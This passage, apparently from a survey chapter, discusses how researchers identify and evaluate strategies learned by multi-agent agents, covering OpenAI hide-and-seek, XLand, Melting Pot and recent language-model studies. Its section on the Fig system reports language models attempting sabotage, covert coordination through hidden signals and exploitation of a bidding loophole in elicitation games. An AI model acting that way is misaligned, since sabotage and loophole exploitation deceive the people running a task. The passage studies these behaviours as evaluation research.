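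The seeker's trick did not emerge from open training, although it resembles something that self-play might discover. Ghose and colleagues gave the seeker a known set of hiding plans (six to eight in the simulated environments) and trained networks only to imitate those plans. They also programmed the seeker to drive the hider towards decision points and to stay out of sight near them. In the real-world tests, a researcher controlled the hider, following a plan from the set. The method assumes that the hider never changes its plan during a game, so a hider that learned to set off in a false direction could mislead the seeker.

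## Finding out what strategy an agent has learned

The seeker in the robots' game of hide-and-seek started with a list of plans its opponent might be following, but researchers studying a trained agent have no such list. To find out what the agent is doing, they can watch its games, count events in them, compare it with agents trained differently, give it new tasks, or use a program to sort the recordings.

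### Watching games and naming stages

Researchers who watch recorded games name and describe the strategies they see, such as "ramp defence". Baker and colleagues illustrate each of their six stages with snapshots from a single game. The snapshots for ramp defence show that securing the ramps and building the fort are parts of one plan, which is hard to tell from a table of numbers.

One well-chosen game does not show how often the agents play that way. *AgentGarten*, in which pretrained models played hide-and-seek, highlights three episodes. A hider blocks an entrance with a panel, a seeker carries a ramp to a wall and climbs over, and another seeker falls short on its first leap, moves the ramp closer and tries again. The last is the most informative, because correcting a failed attempt suggests that the seeker was using the ramp deliberately. The paper matches these episodes to the stages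 reported in 2019, but a viewer looking for those stages may overlook play that fits none of them.

Watching also takes time. Baker and colleagues expect it to become impractical as simulated environments grow, which is why they tried several other methods.

### Measuring what happens to boxes and ramps

Baker and colleagues recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved and how many of each were locked, both in the preparation phase and in the whole game. They plotted the results over training. The table relates these measurements to the stages. Baker and colleagues describe four of the changes, and the entries for running and ramp defence are inferred from what the agents do in those stages.

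| Stage | Change in the statistics | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | little or none | how well the agents hide and chase |
| Fort building | boxes move further and more are locked during preparation | whether the boxes enclose anyone |
| Ramp use | ramps move further in the main phase | where the ramps go, and who moves them |
| Ramp defence | more ramps are locked during preparation | whether the fort is far from the ramps |
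| Box surfing | boxes move slightly further in the main phase | whether a seeker is riding the box or dragging it |
| Surf defence | more boxes are locked during preparation | whether the hiders also have a shelter |

Separating the preparation phase from the main phase helps to identify which team moved an object. Seekers cannot move during preparation, so only hiders can move objects then. In the main phase, either team could have moved them.

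The biggest weakness of measuring how far objects move is that it ignores direction. A seeker dragging a ramp eight metres towards a fort adds as much movement as a hider dragging one eight metres away, although the first is attacking and the second is defending. Taking the maximum across objects loses more information, since one box pushed ten metres across an empty floor counts for more than five boxes moved three metres each to form a wall.

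Box surfing, the strategy that most surprised the researchers, increased box movement only slightly, and someone who had not seen the videos could easily have taken the increase for noise. Researchers also cannot count events they have not thought of. In the food protection game, for example, hiders pushed the seekers into a corner, but statistics about boxes and ramps do not cover the seekers' movement.

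Some statistics measure more directly whether a strategy achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues tracked how much the hiders ate in a version of hide-and-seek with five food pellets, where hiders could eat only while unseen. Consumption fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned ramp defence. Consumption shows whether the forts were working, which box movement does not. But hiders that found another way to eat unseen would produce the same curve.

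### Comparing the agents with novelty seekers

Movement statistics also played a part in the argument that competition produces more useful behaviour than curiosity does. In count-based exploration, the method that Baker and colleagues used to reward agents for novelty, an agent that reached situation s received

r = 0.1 / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times that situation had come up. A first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

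The result depends on which situations the algorithm counts as the same. It sorts each number in the description into one of 30 bins. Two numbers give a box's position on the floor, which makes 30² = 900 possible situations for one box. If rotation adds one number and velocity adds two, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million. The algorithm compresses the descriptions, so the real totals are smaller, but they still grow quickly as more numbers are added. With so many possible situations, an agent can find new ones without touching a box.

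Box movement fell as the description grew, and adding just the boxes' rotation and velocity reduced it substantially. Baker and colleagues also tried *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to predict the output of another that has fixed random parameters. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar situations, so it serves as the reward. This did slightly better than counting with the full description.

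Baker and colleagues conclude that count-based exploration works only if a person first picks out the interesting part of the situation, while hide-and-seek needs no such help. They take this as evidence that competition will scale better to complex environments. Their point about count-based exploration is convincing, but their case for competition is weaker because box movement is itself a measure that someone chose. An agent whose reward depends only on the boxes' positions is rewarded for moving them, so it should score well on box movement whether or not it has learned anything useful. Hiders at the last stage of hide-and-seek lock every box before the seekers can move, so a successful defence leaves no box movement in the main phase.

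The comparison also changed more than one thing at once. The agents with short descriptions played alone, while those with the full description played in groups of one to three. All of them started in one quarter of the play area, so that they had somewhere to explore, while hide-and-seek agents started anywhere. The movement figures are therefore useful for comparing kinds of curiosity, but the claim that hide-and-seek agents behave more purposefully is still based mainly on watching them.

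### Testing agents on new tasks

If an agent has learned to build or to remember, the skill should help it with other tasks. Baker and colleagues checked this with five *transfer tests*, which use the same actions and kinds of objects as hide-and-seek. They trained three kinds of agent on each test: one that had learned hide-and-seek, one that had learned through count-based exploration, and one that started from scratch. They compared how fast the agents learned and how well they performed at the end.

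| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | slightly worse than the novelty seeker |
| Lock and return | find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to cross between three rooms without doors | slightly better than both others |
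| Construction from blueprint | put a box on each of one to four marked sites | slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | enclose a cylinder using three long boxes and five cubes | same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower |

Unlike in the other tests, the agent in object counting cannot move, and its network stays fixed while a small new classifier learns to read the answer from the network's memory. The test therefore measures what the memory already contains. If each box is equally likely to go either way, a classifier that always answers "three on each side" is right 31% of the time, so only a higher score is evidence of memory.

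The score for shelter construction directly measures whether the cylinder is enclosed. At each step, the simulator sends 100 rays towards the cylinder from points along the outer walls, and the agent loses 0.001 points for each ray that hits the cylinder. Over 150 steps, an agent that leaves the cylinder completely exposed loses 15 points. An agent that pushes boxes around without blocking any rays gains nothing, although it would score well on box movement.

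Hide-and-seek training helped modestly on three of the five tests. Most of the comparisons used three training runs per agent, and the blueprint comparison used six. The shelter construction result is the most puzzling, since hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters.

The test may be harder than it looks, however, because it puts one agent in an empty room, while the main game usually has walls to build against and often teammates to help. In two of Baker and colleagues' three experiments with lone hiders and no walls, the hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields instead of building forts.

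The tests also provide a check on the movement statistics, which seem to indicate some skills but not all. Among the novelty seekers, those that had moved boxes more in their earlier training did better on three tests, including shelter construction, but worse at object counting. On the blueprint test, they learned faster at first but were more likely to fail later.

### Transfer at different stages

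Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies saved during each of the six stages. In lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the stage-six policy did 20% better than the stage-one policy. They interpret this as an improvement in memory. Practice could also explain the gain, because the stage-six policy had played at least fifteen times as many games in rooms and corridors. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a stage-one policy the same number of extra games against opponents that never improve.

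In object counting, the policy from stage one did better than all the comparison agents and far better than the policies from later stages, but later training destroyed the ability. Testing only the final policy would have suggested that agents never learned to count objects by playing hide-and-seek.

Performance on the two building tasks was largely unrelated to the stage a policy came from. A policy from stage one, before any tool use, did about as well as policies from later stages. This counts against interpreting the six stages as steps in general ability. Agents clearly get better at hide-and-seek with each stage, but the building tests showed no sign that they also become better at building outside the game.

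### Why the building skill did not carry over

Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills are *entangled* and so hard to adapt. On this view, the skill of building is tied to the circumstances in which the agents learned it, such as having seekers to hide from, and the network has no separate building routine it can use in other tasks. OpenAI notes that the agents visibly move objects precisely enough to build shelters in hide-and-seek, but cannot use this ability elsewhere after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suggest that hide-and-seek training helps with tasks that can reuse the network's way of representing its surroundings, but not with tasks that would have to reuse its way of acting.

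The explanation is plausible, but the tests may have made it harder for agents to reuse learned behavior. Before each test, Baker and colleagues reset the network's final layer, which helps turn its internal representation into actions. This removed part of any building skill the agent had learned. Repeating the tests with that layer intact would show how much the reset matters.

The tests may also underestimate a hider's ability to build. In hide-and-seek, agents observe how much of the preparation phase is left, and the tests set this number to zero. A hider that has learned to build during the preparation phase may respond to zero as it does in the main phase, when it normally stays in its shelter. If agents built faster with the number set to a normal preparation value, this would be good evidence that they have the skill but that it depends on this cue.

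Researchers could also change hide-and-seek into shelter construction one step at a time, by removing the seekers, then the teammates, then the walls, and finally making the agent shelter a cylinder instead of itself. A sudden drop in performance at one step would show that the skill depends on what that step changed. If performance fell a little at each step, entanglement in the broader sense would be more likely.

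Baker and colleagues expected more varied environments to produce skills that transfer better. Recent work with language models gives this some support. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write new two-player games and checked them by having a second model implement the same rules independently. They then trained a small model to imitate a larger one playing these games. The small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5%, compared with 60.6% when the same amount of training text came from only three games. Self-play then raised the score from 62.5% to 64.9%.

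Variety therefore added 1.9 points to a gain of 15.1. Training the small model on the same larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems brought it to 60.8%, so much of the improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model. But Li and colleagues also found that transfer kept growing as they added more families of games, as Baker and colleagues had predicted.

Researchers can also track a skill from one setting to another. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on text games and tracked three patterns of reasoning in their games and in their solutions to mathematics problems. Working through cases one by one was about equally common in games (72%) and mathematics (71%), while recognising patterns was more common in mathematics (45%, compared with 35%). Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games late in training but only 28% of mathematics solutions,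 perhaps partly because few mathematics problems call for it. In hide-and-seek, researchers could record whether agents in the shelter test push boxes together and lock them, even when they fail to finish the shelter.

*Stratagem* (2026) describes a problem similar to entanglement, arguing that ordinary self-play teaches tricks specific to one game because it rewards only the final result. Its remedy is to reinforce games more strongly when the model's reasoning looks general.

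### Grouping recorded games automatically

All the methods so far require someone to decide in advance what to look for, or to watch many games. Jaderberg and colleagues partly avoided this in Capture the Flag by having a program group short segments of play. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general version that needs only recordings of what the agents did and the situations they were in, without rewards or access to the agents' networks.

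A simple example shows why reward is not enough to identify a learned strategy. Three agents in an open space earn reward for reaching any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar rewards but different arrangements of agents and hills. The two runs would look alike on a graph of the rewards.

The method compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers for the group, z, and another for each agent, zᵢ. A network then has to reproduce each agent's actions from the situation and that agent's zᵢ. Training maximises

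J = E[ Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) ] − β(K₁ + K₂)

The first term is large when the network gives high probability to the actions aᵢ that the agents took in each situation s. K₁ penalizes individual codes that are hard to predict from the group's code. K₂ penalizes group codes that lie far from a set of overlapping clusters, whose shape the method also learns. The weight β sets the strength of both penalties. Games with similar behaviour end up with similar codes, so a researcher can plot the codes and look for clusters.

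Having codes for both joint and individual behaviour makes it possible to see which agent changed. In a two-agent coordination game, each agent could go to region A or B, and they earned reward unless both chose B. The method found three clusters of joint behaviour, one for each successful combination. In one training run, the pair kept switching between two of these combinations. The individual codes showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept switching.

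Omidshafiei and colleagues then applied the method to four of the hide-and-seek policies that OpenAI had released, labelled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, and ramp defence. They recorded 100 games with each policy, shuffled them together, and trained the method without the labels. The resulting clusters matched OpenAI's labels well. This is independent evidence that the first four stages are real differences in play, not just interpretations of selected videos.

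The test was fairly easy, though, because the policies came from well-separated points in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues show the match in a plot coloured by OpenAI's labels, but they give no score for how good it is. They did not include box surfing, so the experiment does not show whether the method would have drawn attention to the strategy the designers had missed.

The clusters also don't reflect which strategies developed in response to which. Fort building and ramp defence appeared slightly closer together than ramp use and ramp defence did, even though ramp defence is a response to ramp use. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because the seekers cannot easily reach the hiders during either fort building or ramp defence. Games that look alike can involve different strategies, and comparing actions and positions does not show what the agents were responding to.

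The number of clusters cannot be read as the number of strategies, because it depends on how similar games must be to be grouped together. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped games in which trained agents failed by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. It compared the results of stopping at 10%, 20% and 30% of the largest merging distance, and found fewer groups at each higher threshold. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, hundreds of groups still remained at 30%. Any count of agents' strategies therefore needs to come with the rule for deciding when two games count as the same.

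### Finding behaviour that nobody named

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for unexpected behaviour in language models learning Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. They fed transcripts of the games to a separate language model and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a type of network, to break down that model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as royal titles. They then searched for features that became more or less common during training and had a language model group similar ones.

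One feature corresponded to sending duplicate messages, which was not very surprising because the agent earned 0.02 points for each message in part of the game. While investigating this feature, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries. These earned nothing, so reading the reward function would not have revealed this habit. A search for matching text confirmed that both habits became more common late in training.

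Evidence of what an agent has learned can also appear before its reward changes. Yan and colleagues compared a successful training run with one that stopped improving. The runs' rewards diverged at step 9, but a feature linked to ending a phase of the game correctly had begun to differ between them at step 6. With only one run of each kind, it is too early to say how often a feature would reveal a difference before the reward does.

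Yan and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions of changing behaviour were useful, and many were not. Three developers of the Diplomacy system gave their highest ratings to descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games. The researchers then asked a language model to tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without each description. Only 3 of the 14 descriptions based on summaries significantly improved its accuracy, compared with 26 of the 29 based on grouped features. When people did the same task, 1 of 6 summary descriptions and 7 of 12 feature descriptions helped. A description about using foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because several excerpts contained no example of it.

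Although the short excerpts put descriptions of long-term strategy at a disadvantage, the results are a good reason to distrust a convincing account of what an agent has learned until someone has tested its predictions. The same applies to the names people give to stages of training.

### Eliciting a named behaviour

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that starts with a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and builds games intended to bring it out. A language model breaks the description into more specific behaviours and writes criteria for recognising them. The system then selects text games from a catalogue of 135, or generates new ones, and changes the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions. Finally, it has models play the games and records whether they attempted the behaviour, carried it out and achieved the intended effect.

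Gu and colleagues tested five language models in 204 scenarios, three times each. The models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of games on average. The rate ranged from 79.6% for cooperation to 13.3% for covert coordination, in which players work together through hidden signals.

The system had searched for situations in which the behaviour would be useful, so the 45.2% does not estimate how often the models would behave this way in general. For a fairer comparison, Gu and colleagues built matched controls for 60 scenarios, with the intervention removed. The interventions raised the attempt rate by 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.1). Among individual behaviours, there was clear evidence of an increase only for exploitation (20 points) and sabotage (16 points), and covert coordination did not increase.

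One of the largest effects came from an auction in which a player has 100 coins to bid on three items. In the control, the game rejects bids that add up to more than 100. In the altered version, the game checks each bid separately, so a player can bid 70 on one item and 70 on another. Attempts to exploit this rose from 2 of 15 games to 13 of 15. But the altered version also told players how the new check worked, so it measured their willingness to use a loophole rather than their ability to find one.

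A language model judged most of the behaviour, and Gu and colleagues compared its judgments with people's. In games from the catalogue, the model agreed with a human reviewer on whether an attempt had occurred in 49 of 57 cases (86%), while two human reviewers agreed with each other in 17 of 20 (85%). In newly generated games, an earlier judging model agreed with people 89% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79%. The model therefore seems about as reliable as a human reviewer.

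Programmed checks supplement the judge by searching the game's records for evidence of the behaviour, such as bids over the budget. The behaviour is counted as present if either the judge or a check detects it. This rule makes sense if the checks miss many cases and rarely raise false alarms, but it means that they can only increase the reported rate.

Reviewers also assessed whether the opponents behaved realistically. They accepted 13 of 30 games with fully scripted opponents, and 29 of 30 after Gu and colleagues let a language model control the opponent except at certain planned moments. The second figure is less reliable than it looks because the first two reviewers disagreed on 12 of the 30 games, and a third had to decide.

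A model may also appear to attempt a behaviour because it has misunderstood the game. In one scenario, a player mistook the number of players in a location for a payoff, concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and so began recruiting others.

### Elicitation and discovery

Elicitation can show how often an agent exhibits a behaviour under known conditions, and whether a particular change makes that behaviour more likely. But someone has to name the behaviour first, and OpenAI's researchers could not have named box surfing before they saw it. They could have asked for "exploitation" in general, but a system like Fig would then have built scenarios around loopholes it had designed itself.

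Researchers can use automatic grouping and feature searches without naming a strategy first, but someone then has to look at each unfamiliar cluster and decide whether it is a strategy, an accident or a product of the grouping method. A cluster's size is also a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the size depends on which games the researchers recorded.

If no agent attempts a behaviour in Fig, other scenarios might still bring it out. If grouping produces no unusual cluster, the behaviour may be missing from the recordings or may look too much like ordinary play to stand out.

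The two approaches work best in sequence. Suppose a grouping program had separated out some hide-and-seek games in which seekers cross open floor at the height of a box. A researcher who watched a few of them would recognise box surfing and could write a precise check for when a seeker is on top of a moving box and holding it. The researcher could then run many games in which the hiders have locked the ramps far from the fort, and matched games in which a loose ramp stands beside it. If seekers surf much more often when the ramps are locked away, they probably do it to get around the ramp defence. If they surf equally often in both sets of games, surfing may be little more than a habit.

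## Sampling the scenarios on which agents are tested

How often seekers surf on boxes, like any measure of skill, depends partly on the games in which researchers test them. For a single game such as OpenAI's, researchers mainly have to choose layouts, objects and team sizes. XLand has more than 10³⁷ two-player games and a vast number of worlds to play them in, so researchers can test an agent on only a tiny sample, and what the results mean depends heavily on how they drew it.

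### Why random games are nearly all alike

When Stooke and colleagues created 1,000 games by drawing predicates at random and combining them into goals, none had extreme values of competitiveness or balance. They write that it is almost impossible to get a fully competitive game by random sampling.

Suppose that in the simplest XLand games, each of two players gets one of the 212 predicates at random as a goal, with "not" in front of it half the time. That makes 424 possible goals. One of them is identical to the other player's goal, one is its exact opposite, and the other 422 are unrelated to it. Two unrelated goals have a competitiveness of 2/3, as in the navigation game, so more than 99% of the games would have the same competitiveness. Hide-and-seek would come up about once in 90,000 games.

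Researchers can instead sort games into *buckets*, each covering a range of some property, and draw equally many from each. This can change an average score a lot, as in an invented example with two agents:

| Kind of game | Share of all games | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fully cooperative | 9% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fully competitive | 1% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
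| Average with uniform sampling | | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Average with equal buckets | | 0.53 | 0.70 |

When the same two agents are tested, agent A scores higher with uniform sampling and agent B scores higher with sampling from buckets. Competitive games make up 1% of the uniform sample, so agent A's poor play in them barely lowers its score.

Which average to use depends on how much someone cares about each kind of game, but sampling by bucket gives better data. A uniform sample of 300 games contains about three fully competitive ones, and about one such sample in twenty contains none. A bucketed sample of the same size contains 100. Anyone who prefers the uniform average can still calculate it from the bucketed results by weighting each bucket by its share of all games.

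### Building XLand's test games

Stooke and colleagues built their test set from games with two or three players. They limited each goal to three options of at most three predicates, and each game to six different predicates, so that people could understand the games quickly. They left out trivial games, in which the main player's goal is always or never satisfied. The researchers divided the possible values of competitiveness and balance into buckets, some reserved for extreme values, and put the same number of games in each. Within each bucket, they also spread the games evenly over the number of options and predicates.

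Random sampling would leave some buckets empty, so a program searches for games to fill them:

1. It creates a random game with the required number of options and predicates.
2. It picks one player's goal and tries small edits, such as adding a predicate, removing a "not", or copying an option from the other player's goal.
3. It keeps the edit that brings the game closest to the target competitiveness and balance, then repeats the process until it reaches the target, runs out of attempts, or finds that every edit makes things worse.
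4. It runs the whole search ten times and keeps the best game.

Some targets are impossible to meet. For example, no game with one predicate per player has a competitiveness of 0.25, because the only possible values are 0, 2/3 and 1. Three-player games are two-player games with a third goal added, made by mixing the options of the other two and sometimes negating them. If two players share a goal, adding a third player with the opposite goal raises competitiveness from 0 to 1.

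The published procedure starts with three predicates and adds a recoloured copy of each, choosing new colours until all six are different. Followed literally, it would never finish if one of the three were a hide-and-seek predicate such as "I see the opponent", which mentions no object to recolour. Either the real program makes an exception for such predicates or the generated games contain no goals about players seeing each other. An exception seems more likely, since some test games require a player to put the opponent on a particular floor, which involves no object either.

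The buckets guarantee variety only in the properties the designers chose. For example, an even spread over competitiveness does not ensure that many games depend on sight, reward hiding or require a good memory. Balance is also a questionable property to sort by, because its published values do not follow from its definition.

### Growing harder worlds

Stooke and colleagues created the worlds with a process that makes them harder as an agent learns. The agent plays alone, and its only goal is to get near a particular yellow object. It starts in an open room. At regular intervals, a program picks one of the current training worlds, changes it slightly, and has the agent play the new version 100 times without learning from it. The new world joins the training set if the agent succeeds at least once but less than half the time. A world leaves the set when the agent's last 100 games in it no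 longer meet this condition.

As the agent improves, harder worlds replace the easy ones. The later worlds have long routes, forks, hidden objects, and narrow paths that the agent can easily fall off. The rule accepts some very hard worlds, since one in which the agent succeeds only 1% of the time still has a 63% chance of being accepted.

Stooke and colleagues saved worlds throughout this process and sampled test worlds evenly across creation times, which gave them a range from simple to complex. They mirrored some worlds and moved the objects. They also added worlds with a central island or with door-like gaps between areas, because the process rarely produced these. Every test world contains twelve objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. One of the shapes, the slab, does not appear in any goal.

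Difficulty here means difficulty for one agent looking for an object, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to hide. A yellow cube is easy to find in an open hall with a single thick pillar, but a hider there could stay out of a seeker's sight by circling the pillar. A long, narrow path makes an object hard to reach but may offer nowhere to hide.

### Co-players and held-out tasks

The test set has seven co-players. One does nothing, one acts at random, and the other five are agents from earlier in the project that had trained on simpler versions or parts of the task space, such as games with a single predicate. Stooke and colleagues matched test worlds and games at random to make 1,678 pairs, then combined every pair with each co-player to make 11,746 tasks.

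A separate *validation set* of 2,900 world-game pairs guides the training, for example by determining which agents to copy. At first, its only co-players are one that does nothing and one that acts randomly, but each generation of training adds its best agent. By the fifth generation there are six co-players, which makes 17,400 tasks.

DeepMind (2021), in its summary of the project, describes the evaluation games and worlds as separate from the training data, but the paper gives two accounts of how separate they are. The main text describes excluding from the validation set any games and worlds within a certain distance of the test set. The appendix describes a weaker rule, which rejects a training game only if it matches a test or validation game, counting recoloured versions as matches. Under that rule, an agent tested on the goal "A and B" could have trained on "A and B and C". If this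 rule was used, the results show that the agent can play games it has not trained on, though some of them may be very similar to its training games.

The rule against exact matches still matters for simple games. Only about 180,000 two-player games have one predicate per player, even counting recoloured versions separately, and the agent trained on about 700,000 games. Without the rule, training could easily have covered many of the simplest test games.

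The test set still contained impossible tasks after trivial games were removed. Stooke and colleagues found that no agent scored on a few percent of the test tasks. Most of these required the agent to make the co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The filter for trivial games could not detect these tasks because it checks only the logic of a goal, and "the opponent holds the cube" is logically possible even if the opponent never moves. After the researchers excluded the impossible tasks, the agent earned some reward on every remaining task.

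### The hand-written tasks

Training games come from much the same generator as the test games, although the mix changes as the agent learns. To test agents on situations that the generator would rarely or never produce, Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. Two are hide-and-seek in a simple world, with the agent as hider in one and seeker in the other. Others include capture the cube, king of the hill, football, and stopping a ball from rolling down a slope. Some test a particular ability, such as one in which the agent sees two cubes, loses sight of both when it chooses a path, and has to remember which path leads to the right one.

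The final agent scored on 36 of the 42 tasks, including both versions of hide-and-seek. Three of the six failures involved leading or herding another player, and in at least two of these the co-player was programmed to follow, so those tasks were presumably possible. Two others required the agent to use objects to climb to a higher floor or cross a wide gap. In the last, the agent could see a cube but could not go straight to it.

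These failures are informative because the agent had scored on every solvable task in the much larger generated set. Evidently, thousands of generated tasks did not cover some fairly ordinary skills. But the 42 tasks chosen by the designers are not a representative sample either, so scoring on 36 of them does not mean that the agent can play 86% of the games people might invent. Scoring also requires reaching a rewarding state only once, which is easy in hide-and-seek because a hider that starts behind a wall has already scored.

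### OpenAI's tests outside the training range

Baker and colleagues studied only one game and randomized its rooms, team sizes and objects, so an agent is unlikely to meet exactly the same layout twice. Ordinary training games therefore already test the agent on new layouts of a familiar kind.

Some tests went beyond the training range, with four to six hiders, three or four ramps, or more than nine boxes. With the additional boxes, the hiders' reward declined only slowly. Extra boxes give hiders more material for a fort but also more to lock, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

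Reward can fall because the game is harder, even if the agents are as skilled as before. Suppose each hider independently has a 95% chance of being out of sight at any moment. All three members of a team are then hidden 86% of the time, and all six members of a larger team 74% of the time, so the average reward per step falls from 0.71 to 0.47. To distinguish a harder game from a loss of skill, researchers could train other agents with six hiders from the start and compare the two groups.

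The tests also changed only the number of players and objects. The hiders presumably still faced seekers controlled by the policy they had trained with, so the results do not measure how well the hiders would do against unfamiliar seekers.

### Melting Pot's unfamiliar co-players

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of tests that place agents in a familiar physical environment with new co-players. They argue that this reduces the work of making tests. Building a new environment takes about as much work as designing a computer game, but in a multiplayer game the other players are part of each agent's environment, so training a new group of co-players creates a new test.

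They call the physical game, including its map, objects and rules, a *substrate*. A *scenario* is a substrate together with a *background population* of co-players. The agents under test can train in the substrate as much as they like, but they never meet the background players before the test. Their score is

R = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ]

where the sum covers the m tested agents and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i. The background players' rewards do not count, though researchers can look at them separately to see whether the tested agents harm others.

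The tested agents outnumber the background players in *resident* scenarios and are outnumbered by them in *visitor* scenarios. *Universalisation* scenarios fill every place with copies of one tested agent, to check what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

One visitor scenario in the expanded version of Melting Pot is a harvesting game. Sixteen players eat berries of three colours and can replant unripe ones in another colour. The more berries there are of a colour, the faster that colour ripens, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. Four visitors, the agents being tested, join twelve background players who plant green. The visitors get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, so they average 1.33 points per berry from an even mix and 1 from an all-green field. They still earn more from the green field because it ripens faster, and should therefore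 go along with the majority.

Researchers make background players by deciding how they should behave and training them with rewards for particular events. Some behaviours also need a short program that switches between trained skills. For example, in a game where players must clean a shared river, one background player cleans only if others are cleaning. The researchers then check the trained players in 10 to 30 games and reject any that do not behave as intended.

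Leibo and colleagues found that some agents scored well in training and poorly in the tests. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well among themselves as agents trained to maximise their own reward, but when they played with unfamiliar co-players, their scores were much closer to those of random play. They had only learned to cooperate, so background players who didn't cooperate could exploit them. But in the river game, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random.

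Researchers could test OpenAI's hiders by pairing them with seekers from a separate training run, or with an unfamiliar teammate. The teammate test might be harder, because OpenAI's agents share one policy and every teammate in training learned the same habits. A hider that passes a box across the room may be relying on its teammate to have those habits.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection from about 85 scenarios to more than 250, in over 50 substrates, and added games in which players have different roles. Of the three learning algorithms tested on both versions, the one that came last in 2021 came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had improved it, but suggest that the new scenarios may also have been harder for one of the other two. In one cooking scenario, an agent acting at random beat all the trained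 agents because it stayed out of the way of its competent co-players. A good score there may therefore be a poor measure of an agent's ability to cook or cooperate.

### Recent uses and successors

Melting Pot is still in use. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains one shared policy to play game characters with different personalities, and uses three Melting Pot substrates to check whether the method works outside the simulator built for it. It trains on ten personalities and holds out two. This tests the agent with new personalities of its own, rather than with new co-players as in the original protocol, and two personalities are a very small sample.

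Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which people submitted agents to interact with background co-players in five settings, including haggling, a labour dispute and a reality show. The contest tests how well agents cope with new conditions as well as new partners, whereas Melting Pot keeps the substrate familiar. This is closer to how people might use such agents, but it makes it harder to tell whether the setting or the partner caused a failure. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark that cites Melting Pot, evaluates social adaptation in environments that keep changing.

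### What a fixed set of opponents can miss

XLand's 11,746 test tasks use only seven co-players. Adding more worlds and games would make the results depend less on lucky layouts but would not add co-players. Two of the seven do not react to anything the agent does. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that does nothing faces the same way for the whole game, so a hider only has to get out of its view and stay there. The other five come from the same research project and may share weaknesses with the agent under test.

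The seven results cannot reveal a weakness that none of the seven exploits, however researchers combine them. The professional testers who looked for weaknesses in DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents could study the agents' preferred routes and change their own play to avoid them, whereas a fixed co-player cannot learn about its opponent from one game to the next. Melting Pot's background players are more varied because people design them to behave in particular ways, but they are also fixed during a test, and someone has to think of each behaviour first. Leibo and colleagues suggest adding new background players as learning methods improve.

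A more demanding test would be to freeze the hider and train a new seeker against it. If the seeker learns to find the hider easily, the hider has a weakness that the fixed opponents did not expose. If the seeker fails, the hider may be good or the training may have been inadequate. Leibo and colleagues had this problem when they trained agents directly on their test scenarios to estimate the best possible score. Some of these agents did worse than agents that had never seen the scenario, because the background players were too strong to learn against from scratch. The other agents had learned through self-play, against opponents that improved along with them.

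## Comparing agents through head-to-head results

Training a new opponent against a frozen agent takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start by playing the agents they already have against one another. They put the results in a *payoff matrix*, a table of each agent's average result against every other agent.

### Seekers in rows, hiders in columns

In chess, any player can meet any other, so the rows and columns of a results table can list the same players. In hide-and-seek, two hiders cannot play each other, so the table needs separate lists of hiders and seekers. The setup can also favour one role, since a long preparation phase helps the hiders and an empty hall helps the seekers. A hider that stays out of sight 60% of the time may therefore still be a poor hider, and the fair comparison is with other hiders that face the same seekers.

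A policy that can play both roles, like OpenAI's, could face each opponent twice, once as hider and once as seeker. Adding the two results gives a table like the one for chess, but the total doesn't distinguish an excellent hider that seeks badly from an agent that is average at both.

The invented matrix below shows the share of scoring steps on which the seekers see a hider, for policies saved at three points in training.

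| | Early hiders | Middle hiders | Late hiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early seekers | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle seekers | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Late seekers | 90% | 75% | 50% |

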